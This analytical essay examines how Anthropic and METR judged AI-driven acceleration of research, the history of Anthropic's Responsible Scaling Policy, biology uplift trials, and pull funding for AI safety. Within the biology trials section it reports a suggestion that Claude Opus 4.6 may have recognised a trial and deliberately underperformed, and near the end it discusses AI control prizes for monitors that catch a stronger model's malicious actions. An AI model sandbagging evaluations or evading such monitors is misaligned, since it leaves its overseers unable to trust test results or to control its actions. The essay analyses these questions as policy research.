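Company records are the natural place to start. If spending on computing power jumped just before progress did, computing power is a likely cause. Suppose an index usually rises by 16 points a year, 8 from a tripling of computing power and 8 from better methods. One year it rises by 32, and the records show that computing power grew ninefold. That is two triplings, which account for 16 points, so better methods supplied the other 16, twice their usual 8. The extra tripling therefore accounts for half of the acceleration. The other half is unexplained and could come from AI, new staff or one lucky discovery.

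Splitting the residual further requires knowing how much progress an extra researcher brings, and a company has only a few years of its own history to estimate that from. The records may also be incomplete. Developers also use computing power for many smaller experiments before the final training run, and an increase in that use could speed up the search for better methods without showing up in the size of training runs.

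A better metric can remove some of these confounders. METR has suggested that Anthropic track algorithmic efficiency, which is how little computing power a model needs to reach a given level of performance. Larger training runs do not improve this number, but more staff or more experiments still could.

Comparing teams that have adopted AI tools with teams that have not yet adopted them, much as He and colleagues compared developers, can help rule out causes that affect a whole company. But a discovery by one team soon helps the others too. Comparing whole companies is even harder, because all the leading ones use AI and none can serve as a control. Anterola and colleagues suggest checking whether scores on tests of AI research skills have also started rising faster. If they have not, AI is a less likely cause, but if they have, that shows only that AI was able to help.

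Randomised access to AI tools gives the strongest evidence about individual tasks, although METR found that many developers now refuse to work without AI. A company could avoid this problem by randomising which teams get its newest model first, while the others keep the previous one for three months. This would measure what the new model adds, not what AI adds in total. Companies also have few teams, which makes smaller gains hard to detect. If ten teams got the model at once and ten waited, and output differed between teams by about 50% of the average for unrelated reasons, the trial would usually detect a gain only if it was about 60% or more. It would also miss effects that depend on the company as a whole, such as a queue for computing power that grows when every team works faster.

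### Asking the staff

Surveys are easier to run, and Anthropic relied heavily on one in its February 2026 Risk Report, where it argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work were saturated, so the main evidence was a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether the model, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

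METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found several faults in this survey. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. All 16 people would have chosen that answer if they had each put the chance at 40%, which is not very low. Staff could see from the survey's title and introduction that its purpose was to help rule a safety level in or out, and the questions in the key table were about abilities that "we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing might lead people to understate what the model could do.

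Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them and later explained that these staff had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with those who chose the lowest answer, so it could only find answers that were mistakenly high. METR had no reason to think that staff came under strong pressure, though it saw only summaries of these exchanges. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR (2026) points out in the original version of its review that Anthropic counted the missing answer as a no.

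METR also objected to the question itself, because AI could speed up progress dramatically without replacing a researcher. If AI systems did all the coding, ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, no researcher's whole job would be automated, yet progress might be many times faster. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but based this on its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any important field. It recommended a larger sample, neutral wording and an answer such as "below 1%".

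Anthropic's later polls asked about productivity, and in March 2026 the median estimate among 130 research staff was that they could produce about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as without any AI. The question covered only the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* still says the true gain was probably somewhat smaller, and cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

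The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October, Anthropic staff using the most capable internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double their estimate from a few months earlier. METR treated these answers, which came from informal polls on the company's chat system, as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them and an individual's productivity is not the same as the company's rate of progress.

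The two can differ widely even if every answer is honest. Suppose AI makes the steps that take up half of a research project's time 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The project then takes 0.5 + 0.5/12, or 54%, of its former time, so it goes 1.85 times as fast. Even if the sped-up steps took no time at all, the project could go only twice as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. Anthropic reports that it has already met one such limit, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

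### Code share and the automation index

Anthropic has also reported, from its own records, that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure counts lines merged into production that Anthropic can trace to Claude. It may be too low, since the tracing has gaps and some of the remaining lines came from other automatic tools. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

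The amount of code has also grown. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Together, the two figures suggest that most of Claude's code is additional. If an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 800, and Claude writes 80% of them, then 640 lines come from Claude and 160 from elsewhere, which is more than the original 100.

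Code share is therefore a poor measure of acceleration. It measures how much of the code AI wrote, but not whether anyone needed that code. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that would not otherwise have happened. Code share also can't exceed 100%, so once it has reached 80%, it can rise by at most 20 more percentage points, however much research speeds up.

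Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models. A rise in the index shows that staff are handing over more responsibility, but they might hand over work that Claude does no faster than they did. If the 26% would otherwise have taken 26% of the time, and Claude did it instantly, research would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger speed-up would have to come from AI's help with the work that people still lead.

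Tests of research skill have similar limits as evidence of acceleration. Anthropic measures how much faster each new model can make a piece of training code run. Claude Opus 4 reached about three times the original speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. The company cautions against reading these numbers as a real gain in training speed, because they depend on how much room for improvement the code leaves.

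In another test, models proposed the next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone off course. A second model, which could see how each session turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. By the second model's assessment, the models' judgement has improved, but the results give little indication of how often staff follow such advice or what they gain from it.

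### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR's investigation at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR had access to data on training and computing power, results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at close to twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's capability index, the rate since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

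METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but described this figure as very uncertain. People at Anthropic used AI mainly as an assistant, and fully autonomous AI contributions were not yet the main source of progress.

Anthropic's threshold is ambiguous when applied to these numbers. If progress sped up to 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the 0.9 increase, or 0.72, the rate without AI would have been 1.18 times the old one. Progress was then 1.9 times as fast as in the past, but only 1.9 / 1.18, or 1.6, times as fast as it would have been without AI. Anthropic's wording refers to the rate expected without significant AI contributions, which makes 1.6 the relevant figure. On that reading, the clause about headcount and computing power adds little, because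 the comparison already excludes their effects. If the wording means the historical rate, the relevant figure is 1.9, and the clause is needed to separate AI's contribution from theirs.

Both figures are too uncertain to support a firm conclusion. With the top of METR's interval, the same calculation gives 2.1 times the rate without AI. AI probably already helped a little in 2024 and 2025, so the old rate may overstate what people could have done alone, in which case AI's true effect is larger. But METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. It also noted that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may overstate real improvement.

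The estimate also depends on which models are included. It was 1.7 in the earlier system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 and rose to 1.9 when METR included newer models that Anthropic had not released. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models could still argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the underlying rate had not changed. Anterola and colleagues had foreseen this problem. Their rule would ideally use the date a model becomes available inside the company, because a developer could otherwise put off crossing the threshold by delaying a release.

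Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence behind METR's conclusions about risk. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to verify, but argued that publishing the exact causes of the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, and it implies that an attribution clause will be hardest to audit where the evidence is best.

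### When did Anthropic cross its threshold?

People with much of the same information reached different conclusions about how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic said its research was significantly faster because of AI but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as thezvi reports. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thought the evidence showed that Anthropic had crossed it.

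On 9 November, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 stated that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". A day later, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had determined the threshold was met. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it observed from current ones. Zinner observes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

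Acting on a forecast lets a company respond earlier than waiting for a measured rate. The measurement always lags because the researchers who built a model did not yet have that model to help them, so its effect on progress appears only in its successors. A company that waits for a full year of doubled progress will already have been past the point the threshold is supposed to mark for that whole year. However, nobody outside the company can check its forecast, and a company under commercial pressure could just as easily forecast less progress.

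The fivefold rule from July would not have settled the dispute, because a rate of 1.9 times the baseline is far below five. A year at that rate produces nearly 11 months of extra progress, almost the 12 months that Anterola and colleagues calculated for both companies' thresholds. Their rule would still not be met, because it is based on the rate and not on the extra progress that made the two thresholds equivalent.

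### Whether the cause should matter

Anterola and colleagues avoid the problem of attribution by arguing that faster progress could justify more safeguards whatever its cause, because it also brings forward other dangers, such as AI that helps with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A hospital protecting its computers from a new model has the same few months to prepare whether the developer used better AI assistants or more chips to build it. On this view, a threshold should depend only on the rate of progress. Outsiders could also audit such a threshold more easily, and a company could not postpone action by disputing the cause.

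One reason to keep the cause in the threshold is that it affects how long the acceleration may last. An acceleration that comes from buying more chips lasts only as long as a company can keep increasing its purchases. If AI is responsible, each better model may help to build the next one sooner, so the acceleration could reinforce itself. Two companies with the same rate of progress today might therefore need different precautions. Without an attribution clause, a single large training run or a change in the benchmarks that make up the index would also trigger the threshold, and a developer that had to tighten its safeguards after several false alarms might stop taking the alarms seriously.

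The measured rate of progress is enough to justify protection against models that arrive sooner, and waiting to prove the cause would use up the time needed for that protection. The cause still matters for predicting whether the rate will keep rising. METR saw no evidence of major limits in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop Anthropic's progress over the following 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR was not confident in this conclusion and changed its mind several times during the investigation. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the analysis of those limits.

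## Fixing thresholds in advance for safeguards

Anthropic set its threshold for faster AI progress in advance, yet people with much the same evidence disagreed about whether the company had reached it. Developers have also set thresholds in advance for other dangers, mainly biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic has the longest public record of applying them, from the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to a complete rewrite in February 2026.

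### Why decide before the result is known

A developer usually has to decide whether to hold back a model after spending heavily on training it, while customers wait and rivals prepare their own releases. Under that pressure, people can easily talk themselves into reading an unclear result as a safe one. This is harder if they fixed the decision rule a year earlier, when nobody knew whether it would favour release. If the rule and the result are both published, outsiders can also compare them, instead of only arguing about whether the company's judgement was reasonable.

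Thresholds might also help rival companies coordinate. A company that delays a model alone loses customers, but it loses far fewer if its competitors must add the same protections at the same point. Anterola and colleagues argue that the companies' current thresholds are too different, and too hard to audit, to allow this coordination. A company can claim to meet commitments like its competitors' while acting on weaker ones, and the others then feel pressure to follow. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose common minimum thresholds.

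In April 2026, two new models attempted a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 tries and Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. OpenAI had a preset cyber threshold called High, so it classified GPT-5.5 as High, added safeguards and started an access programme for trusted users. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, so the more capable model triggered no response under its policy. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February, it did announce faster detection of cyber misuse and said it might block malicious traffic, but it had made no earlier promise against which outsiders could judge whether such measures were enough.

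### Five versions of one policy

Each threshold in Anthropic's policy required a set of safeguards called an AI Safety Level, or ASL. Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it better understood more capable models.

In its announcement of version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped the policy would push its own staff to build safeguards faster and that competitors would copy it. It had also hoped that each time a threshold was crossed, the evidence would help persuade other companies and governments to act. By the time models needed protections that no company could build alone, it hoped governments would be ready to help.

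| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Introduced safety levels, with tests specified in advance |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaced those tests with a duty to argue that a model is far enough below each threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; dropped a promise to define each level's tests by the time models reached the level below |
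| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Replaced the promise to withhold unsafe models with public goals and regular risk reports |

After the 2024 revision, Anthropic's policy still defined the threshold in words but no longer fixed in advance the metric that would show whether a model had reached it. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), tests fixed in advance could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and the most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Anthropic also dropped a fixed sixfold safety buffer because nobody could say how large it should be.

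Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) states that all of the company's models were still under ASL-2 when version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025. Later that month, Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time, for Claude Opus 4. Its reason for excluding insiders was sensible. The weapons threat it had in mind involves many people getting an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft by an employee. Still, Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it first had to meet it, and readers outside the company had little way to tell whether it did so to fix a flaw in the policy or to make compliance easier.

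Anthropic lists several successes. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it built and improved classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and it found the standard affordable. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require large developers to publish such frameworks.

This is a company's assessment of its own policy, and rivals might have written frameworks anyway, since governments were seeking voluntary commitments from the same companies in 2023 and 2024. The evidence that the policy had an effect inside Anthropic is somewhat better. Holden Karnofsky, who helped to devise such policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, believes the company would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks without the policy. The work needed cooperation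 from many departments with other priorities, and a public commitment gave them a reason to help. But he is unsure whether this protection was worth the effort.

### What made the levels ambiguous

Thresholds mostly failed to produce the hoped-for agreement about risk. Anthropic found preset levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because models clearly approached a threshold without clearly passing it. This is partly because most of its tests can indicate that a risk is low but not that it is high. A model that fails an easy test of biological knowledge is unlikely to be much help to a weapon maker, while a model that passes might or might not be.

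In one pair of tests, a model works through the tasks needed to acquire a dangerous virus. A score below 50% rules out the risk that ASL-3 addresses, a score above 80% rules it in, and anything between calls for more testing. On the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89%, Opus 4.5 scored 84.5% and the newer Opus 4.6 scored 79%. By a strict reading of these thresholds, Opus 4.6 needed more testing, although all three models scored around 90% on the second test. Anthropic treated the 79% as being at the threshold, which is reasonable, but it made that judgement after seeing the result.

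Opus 4.6 scored 48% on a set of virology questions with images, where experts average 22%. Anthropic says such results no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, but do not support one that it is high either.

The wording of the thresholds also caused problems. The higher of Anthropic's two weapons thresholds concerns "significant help" to capable teams seeking novel weapons. Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic conceded in the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that, read literally, "many models already" gave such help. Anthropic said this reading did not match the risk it was worried about and that it would probably revise the wording. It may be right about the risk, but a threshold no longer constrains a company that decides what it means after its models have met the literal definition.

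### A ratio of 1.97 against a mark of 2

Anthropic set its clearest preset thresholds in biology for its virology uplift trials, in which people with PhD-level expertise tried to write a complete protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. One group could use a Claude model, while a control group had only the internet. The consultancy Deloitte designed the trial and the scoring. Before the trial of Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered two results for the group with the model that would each count as an important signal: an average score more than twice the control group's, or fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of a possible 18.

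| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Ratio to control group | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 1.82 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, as first reported | 4 days | 0.67 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, as later reported | 4 days | 0.61 | not given | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | not given | 6.6 |

Anthropic changed the time limit between the trials, so the first two ratios can't be read simply as a steady approach to the threshold. Dividing each average score by its ratio gives control group scores of about 0.27 with two days and 0.34 with four. Anthropic was right to compare each model with its own control group, because comparing Opus 4.5 with the earlier one would have given a ratio of 2.44, well above the threshold. If the control group's score stayed at 0.34, the later Opus 4.5 average of 0.61 gives a ratio of 1.80, slightly lower than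 that of Opus 4.

A ratio also depends on how well people do without help. If scores cannot exceed 1 and the control group averages 0.55, no model can double that average, however useful it is. Giving both groups more time can make doubling impossible by raising the control group's average above 0.5.

How much the small samples and missing confidence intervals matter depends on the size of the groups and the spread of scores within them. For two groups of n people with average scores m₁ and m₀ and the same standard deviation s, the uncertainty in the logarithm of the ratio is roughly

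standard error = √[(s/m₁)²/n + (s/m₀)²/n].

Suppose each group had ten people and scores had a standard deviation of 0.2 (both figures are invented). The standard error would be about 0.21, and the 95% interval around 1.97 would run from 1.3 to 3.0, so the true uplift could be modest or far above the threshold. To show that the true ratio was below 2 after measuring 1.97, Anthropic would need more than 7,000 experts in each group. If the measured ratio were 1.5, about 24 people in each group would be enough to bring the top of the interval just below 2. A threshold like this can therefore be used to decide a case only when the measured result is far from it.

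The lower result for Opus 4.6 is also hard to interpret. Participants had one day less than those who used Opus 4.5, which could have lowered their scores. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the model may also have recognised that it was in a trial and deliberately given less help than it could. The difference could equally be due to chance.

Another of Anthropic's trials had a better rule. Twenty molecular biologists spent up to 20 hours over three days designing novel biological workflows. The rule, which Anthropic registered in advance, required both a significant difference between the groups and some participants who succeeded completely. The group with Claude scored about twice as high as the control group, but the graders did not broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed. If the rule had required only a doubling, the trial would have met it with plans that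 the graders did not expect to work. But requiring complete success can miss a real risk in a group this small. If a model could give one person in fifty a workable plan, ten participants would probably not include that person.

### When the mark moves

In the system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the threshold for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8. It had warned in the previous card that it might revise its thresholds. In the new card, it said further analysis and expert advice had shown that the new threshold better represented the difficulties people would face in a laboratory.

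A simple calculation supports the change. One critical failure is probably enough to ruin a protocol. If the 18 possible failures were equally likely and independent, only 0.75¹⁸, or about 0.6%, of protocols would have none at an average of 4.5 failures per protocol. At an average of 1.8, about 15% would have none. Real failures probably cluster in the weaker protocols, so both percentages may be too low, but most protocols would still fail at an average of 4.5.

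*Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that participants using the model averaged 4.3 critical failures. That result would have crossed the old threshold but was far from the new one. Anthropic had changed the threshold two months before it released Mythos Preview, and nothing suggests that it did so to help this model pass. But Anthropic both had to act on the threshold and chose when to revise it. It could have shown how much depended on the revision by publishing each later result against both thresholds.

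### Slow trials and short-lived tests

Studies that measure what people can do take months, and developers now release new models faster than that. Anthropic says it supported an extensive laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies end. A nine-month study that began with Opus 4.5 in late November 2025 would have ended in August 2026, after the release of Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Results from the randomised trial of novices came out in February 2026 but covered models from mid-2025. A late result is still useful as a lower bound if each new model helps people at least as much as the last, but the trial of Opus 4.6 leaves that assumption unproven.

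Automated tests are faster, but they do not replace such studies. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold for novel weapons, highlights how much that conclusion depended on labor-intensive evaluations. The newest automated test the reviewers knew of for that threshold dated from May 2026.

Automatic tests also become less useful as models improve. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. About 14 months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had corrected some of the problems between the two scores, so they are not strictly comparable, but the corrections could explain only a small part of the rise. If the odds of solving a problem grew at a constant rate, the score went from 20% to 80% in about six months.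 A test separates models poorly outside that range, so if a committee took a year to agree on a threshold for such a test, the test could be useless by the time they finished. METR's task suite has also reached its limit, because METR considers time horizons above 16 hours unreliable on its tasks and Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16.

The same happened with Anthropic's tests of dangerous abilities. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 60% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 93%, and Anthropic declared the test saturated. Anthropic had also set a threshold of 0.6 on a suite of AI research tasks. If a model scored below it, Anthropic could rule out that the model was able to replace a junior researcher. Opus 4.5 scored 0.604, which obliged Anthropic only to look more closely, and it did so mainly by asking its staff.

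The criterion for that survey was much looser. Anthropic would conclude that the model had not reached the threshold if fewer than half of the participants thought it could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of the productivity gain was below threefold. With 18 participants, eight could have said the model could already do the job without preventing that conclusion. None did, which is stronger evidence than the rule required.

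The blogger thezvi thought that Anthropic was right to release Opus 4.6 but that the process behind the decision "is breaking down". He thought the formal tests were no longer very informative and the company was relying on general impressions, though he also considered every other developer's system worse.

Anthropic could have avoided some of this by keeping a stock of harder tests and publishing a rule for when one replaces another, but the basic trade-off would remain. Outsiders can easily check a threshold that names a test and a score, but it becomes obsolete when the test does. A threshold defined as "significant help" to a weapon maker can last for years, but people will disagree about when a model has reached it.

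### Acting without proof

One answer to ambiguity is to treat a model as dangerous until somebody shows that it isn't. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required the company to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. ASL-3 came into force this way for Opus 4. Anthropic describes the decision as precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons.

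OpenAI has used similar language. Anterola and colleagues report that it said it did "not have definitive evidence" that GPT-5 met its High threshold for biology but treated the model as High anyway. In August 2026, OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, for cyber risk. On 1 September it said Astra had reached Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model, reserving the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

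This approach gives companies a reason to test more, because they must show that a model is safe. If they had to act only on definitive evidence of danger, they could avoid acting by testing less. But "cannot rule out" gives readers little information, since it could mean a 2% chance of danger or a 60% chance. Companies' judgments are also hard to compare. In November 2025, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro was below its threshold for help with such weapons, which is worded much like the thresholds that Anthropic and OpenAI had treated as crossed. Without a common test, an outsider can't tell whether Gemini 3 Pro was less helpful than the other companies' models or Google DeepMind wanted more proof.

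Precaution also depends on what it costs. If safeguards cost C and would prevent a loss of L should the model prove dangerous, adding them is worthwhile when the probability of danger p satisfies

p > C / L.

Suppose the loss is $5 billion. Filters that cost $50 million are worth adding if the probability of that loss is at least 1%. If the only effective response is a pause that costs $4 billion, the probability has to reach 80%. A company deciding for itself may require an even higher probability before it pauses, since it pays for the pause while most of the harm would fall on other people.

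ASL-3 placed a small burden on Anthropic, but the next levels placed a much larger one because they called for protection against theft by states. The research organisation RAND considers the security needed against the most capable attackers "currently not possible". Crossing the higher thresholds would therefore have meant stopping or slowing down, perhaps for years. Karnofsky says that he felt enormous pressure to find that models were below them. The rule was meant to protect judgement from commercial pressure but had started to add to that pressure, although Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions.

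### Public goals in place of a promise

Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The demanding safeguards are now recommendations to the industry. Anthropic itself promises a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals against which it will grade its own progress, and a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its models' abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk. If it judges the risk from AI systems like its own to be high but goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar risks, it has to explain that reasoning and get approval from its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.

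Karnofsky defends the change by arguing that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as a runner may go faster trying for a personal record than for a world record. He thinks the old policy based its targets on what would make the risk low, so some of them were impossible to meet. He also doubts that any single threshold could come early enough to prevent serious risk and late enough for the evidence to convince governments. In his view, a company that paused alone before that evidence existed would look alarmist and help less careful rivals. Finally, he expects a company to report risks more honestly if it does not have to stop whenever it admits to a danger.

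Critics reply that the change removes what made the policy worth having. A company that may revise its goals and keep releasing models can do so when stopping would be expensive, which is the situation a threshold set in advance was supposed to cover. Karnofsky accepts that it is fair to worry about companies reasoning their way to convenient answers, but he argues that a rigid promise about a fast-changing technology can also commit a company to the wrong thing. The failures in biology support his view that good thresholds are hard to write. They give less support to his case against a rigid promise, because Anthropic could have kept a duty to stop and tied it to better evidence.

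Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has not contained the risk itself but has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. The first may rarely hold while several companies are close together in capability.

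Some of the roadmap's goals are more informative than others. Anyone can check whether Anthropic has published proposals for government policy, but that measures output. The goal of launching ambitious security projects measures effort. The goal closest to an outcome is to build a method of attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, who earn rewards for reporting them. Only Anthropic has the data to judge whether it has met that goal, and it could meet it just because the outsiders lost interest.

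In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had met its own goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI both wrote the definition and made the measurements. People still direct the work, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. The claim may well be true under OpenAI's definition, but a stricter one could require an intern to finish most such tasks without help.

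Outside review is the obvious remedy, but Version 3.0 requires it only when a Risk Report both covers a model that meets the threshold for doubled AI progress and leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the conclusions. The reviewer then sees a nearly complete version and publishes a commentary. Reviewing organisations cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, but Anthropic selects them, and its own officers and oversight bodies decide whether the omissions are serious enough to require a review. Anthropic has gone further than the rule requires by having METR review the February report. METR found the faults in the report's staff survey and could publish criticism, but it could not delay a release.

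The first large test of the new arrangement came in November 2026, when Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for faster AI progress. Version 2.2 had required at least protection against theft by states once a model could dramatically accelerate AI development. Under the new policy, the company could acknowledge the acceleration without having to stop. This is equally consistent with Karnofsky's prediction that companies will be more candid when candour has fewer consequences for them and with the critics' complaint that crossing a threshold now changes too little.

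## Fixing targets in advance for payment: prizes, purchase commitments and outcome contracts

Anthropic could rewrite its thresholds because it had set them for itself. A funder who promises to pay for a result is less free to change the target, since other people may spend years and their own money relying on that promise. If the target is badly worded, the funder must either pay for something of little use or refuse and face accusations of cheating.

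Pull funding is money promised in advance to whoever delivers a specified result, whereas push funding, such as a research grant, pays for the work whether or not it succeeds. Prizes are the best-known kind of pull funding. In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy or subsidise a future product from any supplier that meets a published standard. An outcome contract pays the provider of a service, such as job training, according to a measured result.

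### Why funders are considering prizes

In 2026, several people proposed large-scale pull funding for AI safety, mainly because they expected more money than existing grantmakers could handle. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which could come to about $38 billion. Supporters of pull funding estimate that only 30 to 60 people worldwide do serious grantmaking in AI safety. In 2025, three investigators at the funder Coefficient Giving evaluated more than $140 million in technical safety grants, or about $47 million each.

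Grantmakers also have to choose whom to fund in advance, and they tend to choose people from circles they already know. A funder may be sure that a cheap way to stop the theft of AI models would be valuable but not know who could invent one, and a prize lets them pay for the invention anyway. Investors might back promising contestants in return for a share of the winnings.

The proposals include a prize of $100 million or more for one hard, clearly defined goal, and bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for smaller results, such as reproducing a paper's central claim. Under another proposal, donors would top up the price of auditing tools that meet a specification. One supporter would first spend a few million dollars choosing the targets, for example by giving researchers play money to divide among possible goals.

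The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, makes a general case for pull funding, arguing that markets underpay for inventions that rivals can easily copy or whose benefits go largely to people who never buy them. CGD describes a slate of pull mechanisms worth $10 billion to $12 billion, for products from water sensors to antiviral drugs, and hopes new AI fortunes will fund them. None concerns AI safety, so a funder in that field would have to write the targets from scratch.

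Delaney, in *AI safety prizes*, adds a financial reason. If investments grow quickly, a funder who pays later can keep the money invested and pay out more than twice as much. A commenter replied that this helps only if the funder expects higher returns than the contestants do. If everyone can double their money in a year, a £2 million prize next year is worth no more to a contestant than £1 million today.

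### Can anyone write down the target?

Delaney nonetheless doubts that anyone can specify a solution to the alignment problem, or even to a narrow part of it, in enough detail for a technical prize. If the winning conditions are bad, people will meet them without solving the problem. Even good conditions might draw researchers away from more important work.

One reply is to let experts decide. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that would pay out only if a diverse panel of safety researchers agreed with high certainty that someone had solved alignment. But progress will probably come in many steps, and a single prize at the end would not reward the earlier ones. Panels also take up experts' time, and contestants may learn to please the judges instead of doing the best work.

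A commenter proposed awarding prizes in hindsight. For each year from 2027, ten successive juries would each award $10 million to whoever had most helped things go well in that year. Covering ten years would cost $1 billion. Nobody would have to define success in advance, and later juries could correct earlier ones. But a researcher deciding what to work on would have to guess what juries up to ten years later would value.

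The other reply is to choose narrower goals. Delaney thinks hardware is the most promising area, and gives the example of devices that would let a data centre run finished AI models but not train new ones. A funder could promise to buy a set number of these devices, or reward a prototype that met stated requirements for cost and quality. A buyer can measure a device's price and speed fairly easily, but showing that nobody can bypass it is much harder, because a later attacker may succeed where the testers failed.

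AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it might be working against its users, falls somewhere in between. Delaney suggests a prize for building a supervisor from a weak model that catches a stronger model's malicious actions with some minimum reliability and limited computing power. The rules would also need to limit false alarms, to rule out a supervisor that flags everything. They would have to specify the exact weak model too, or a team could win by waiting for next year's more capable one.

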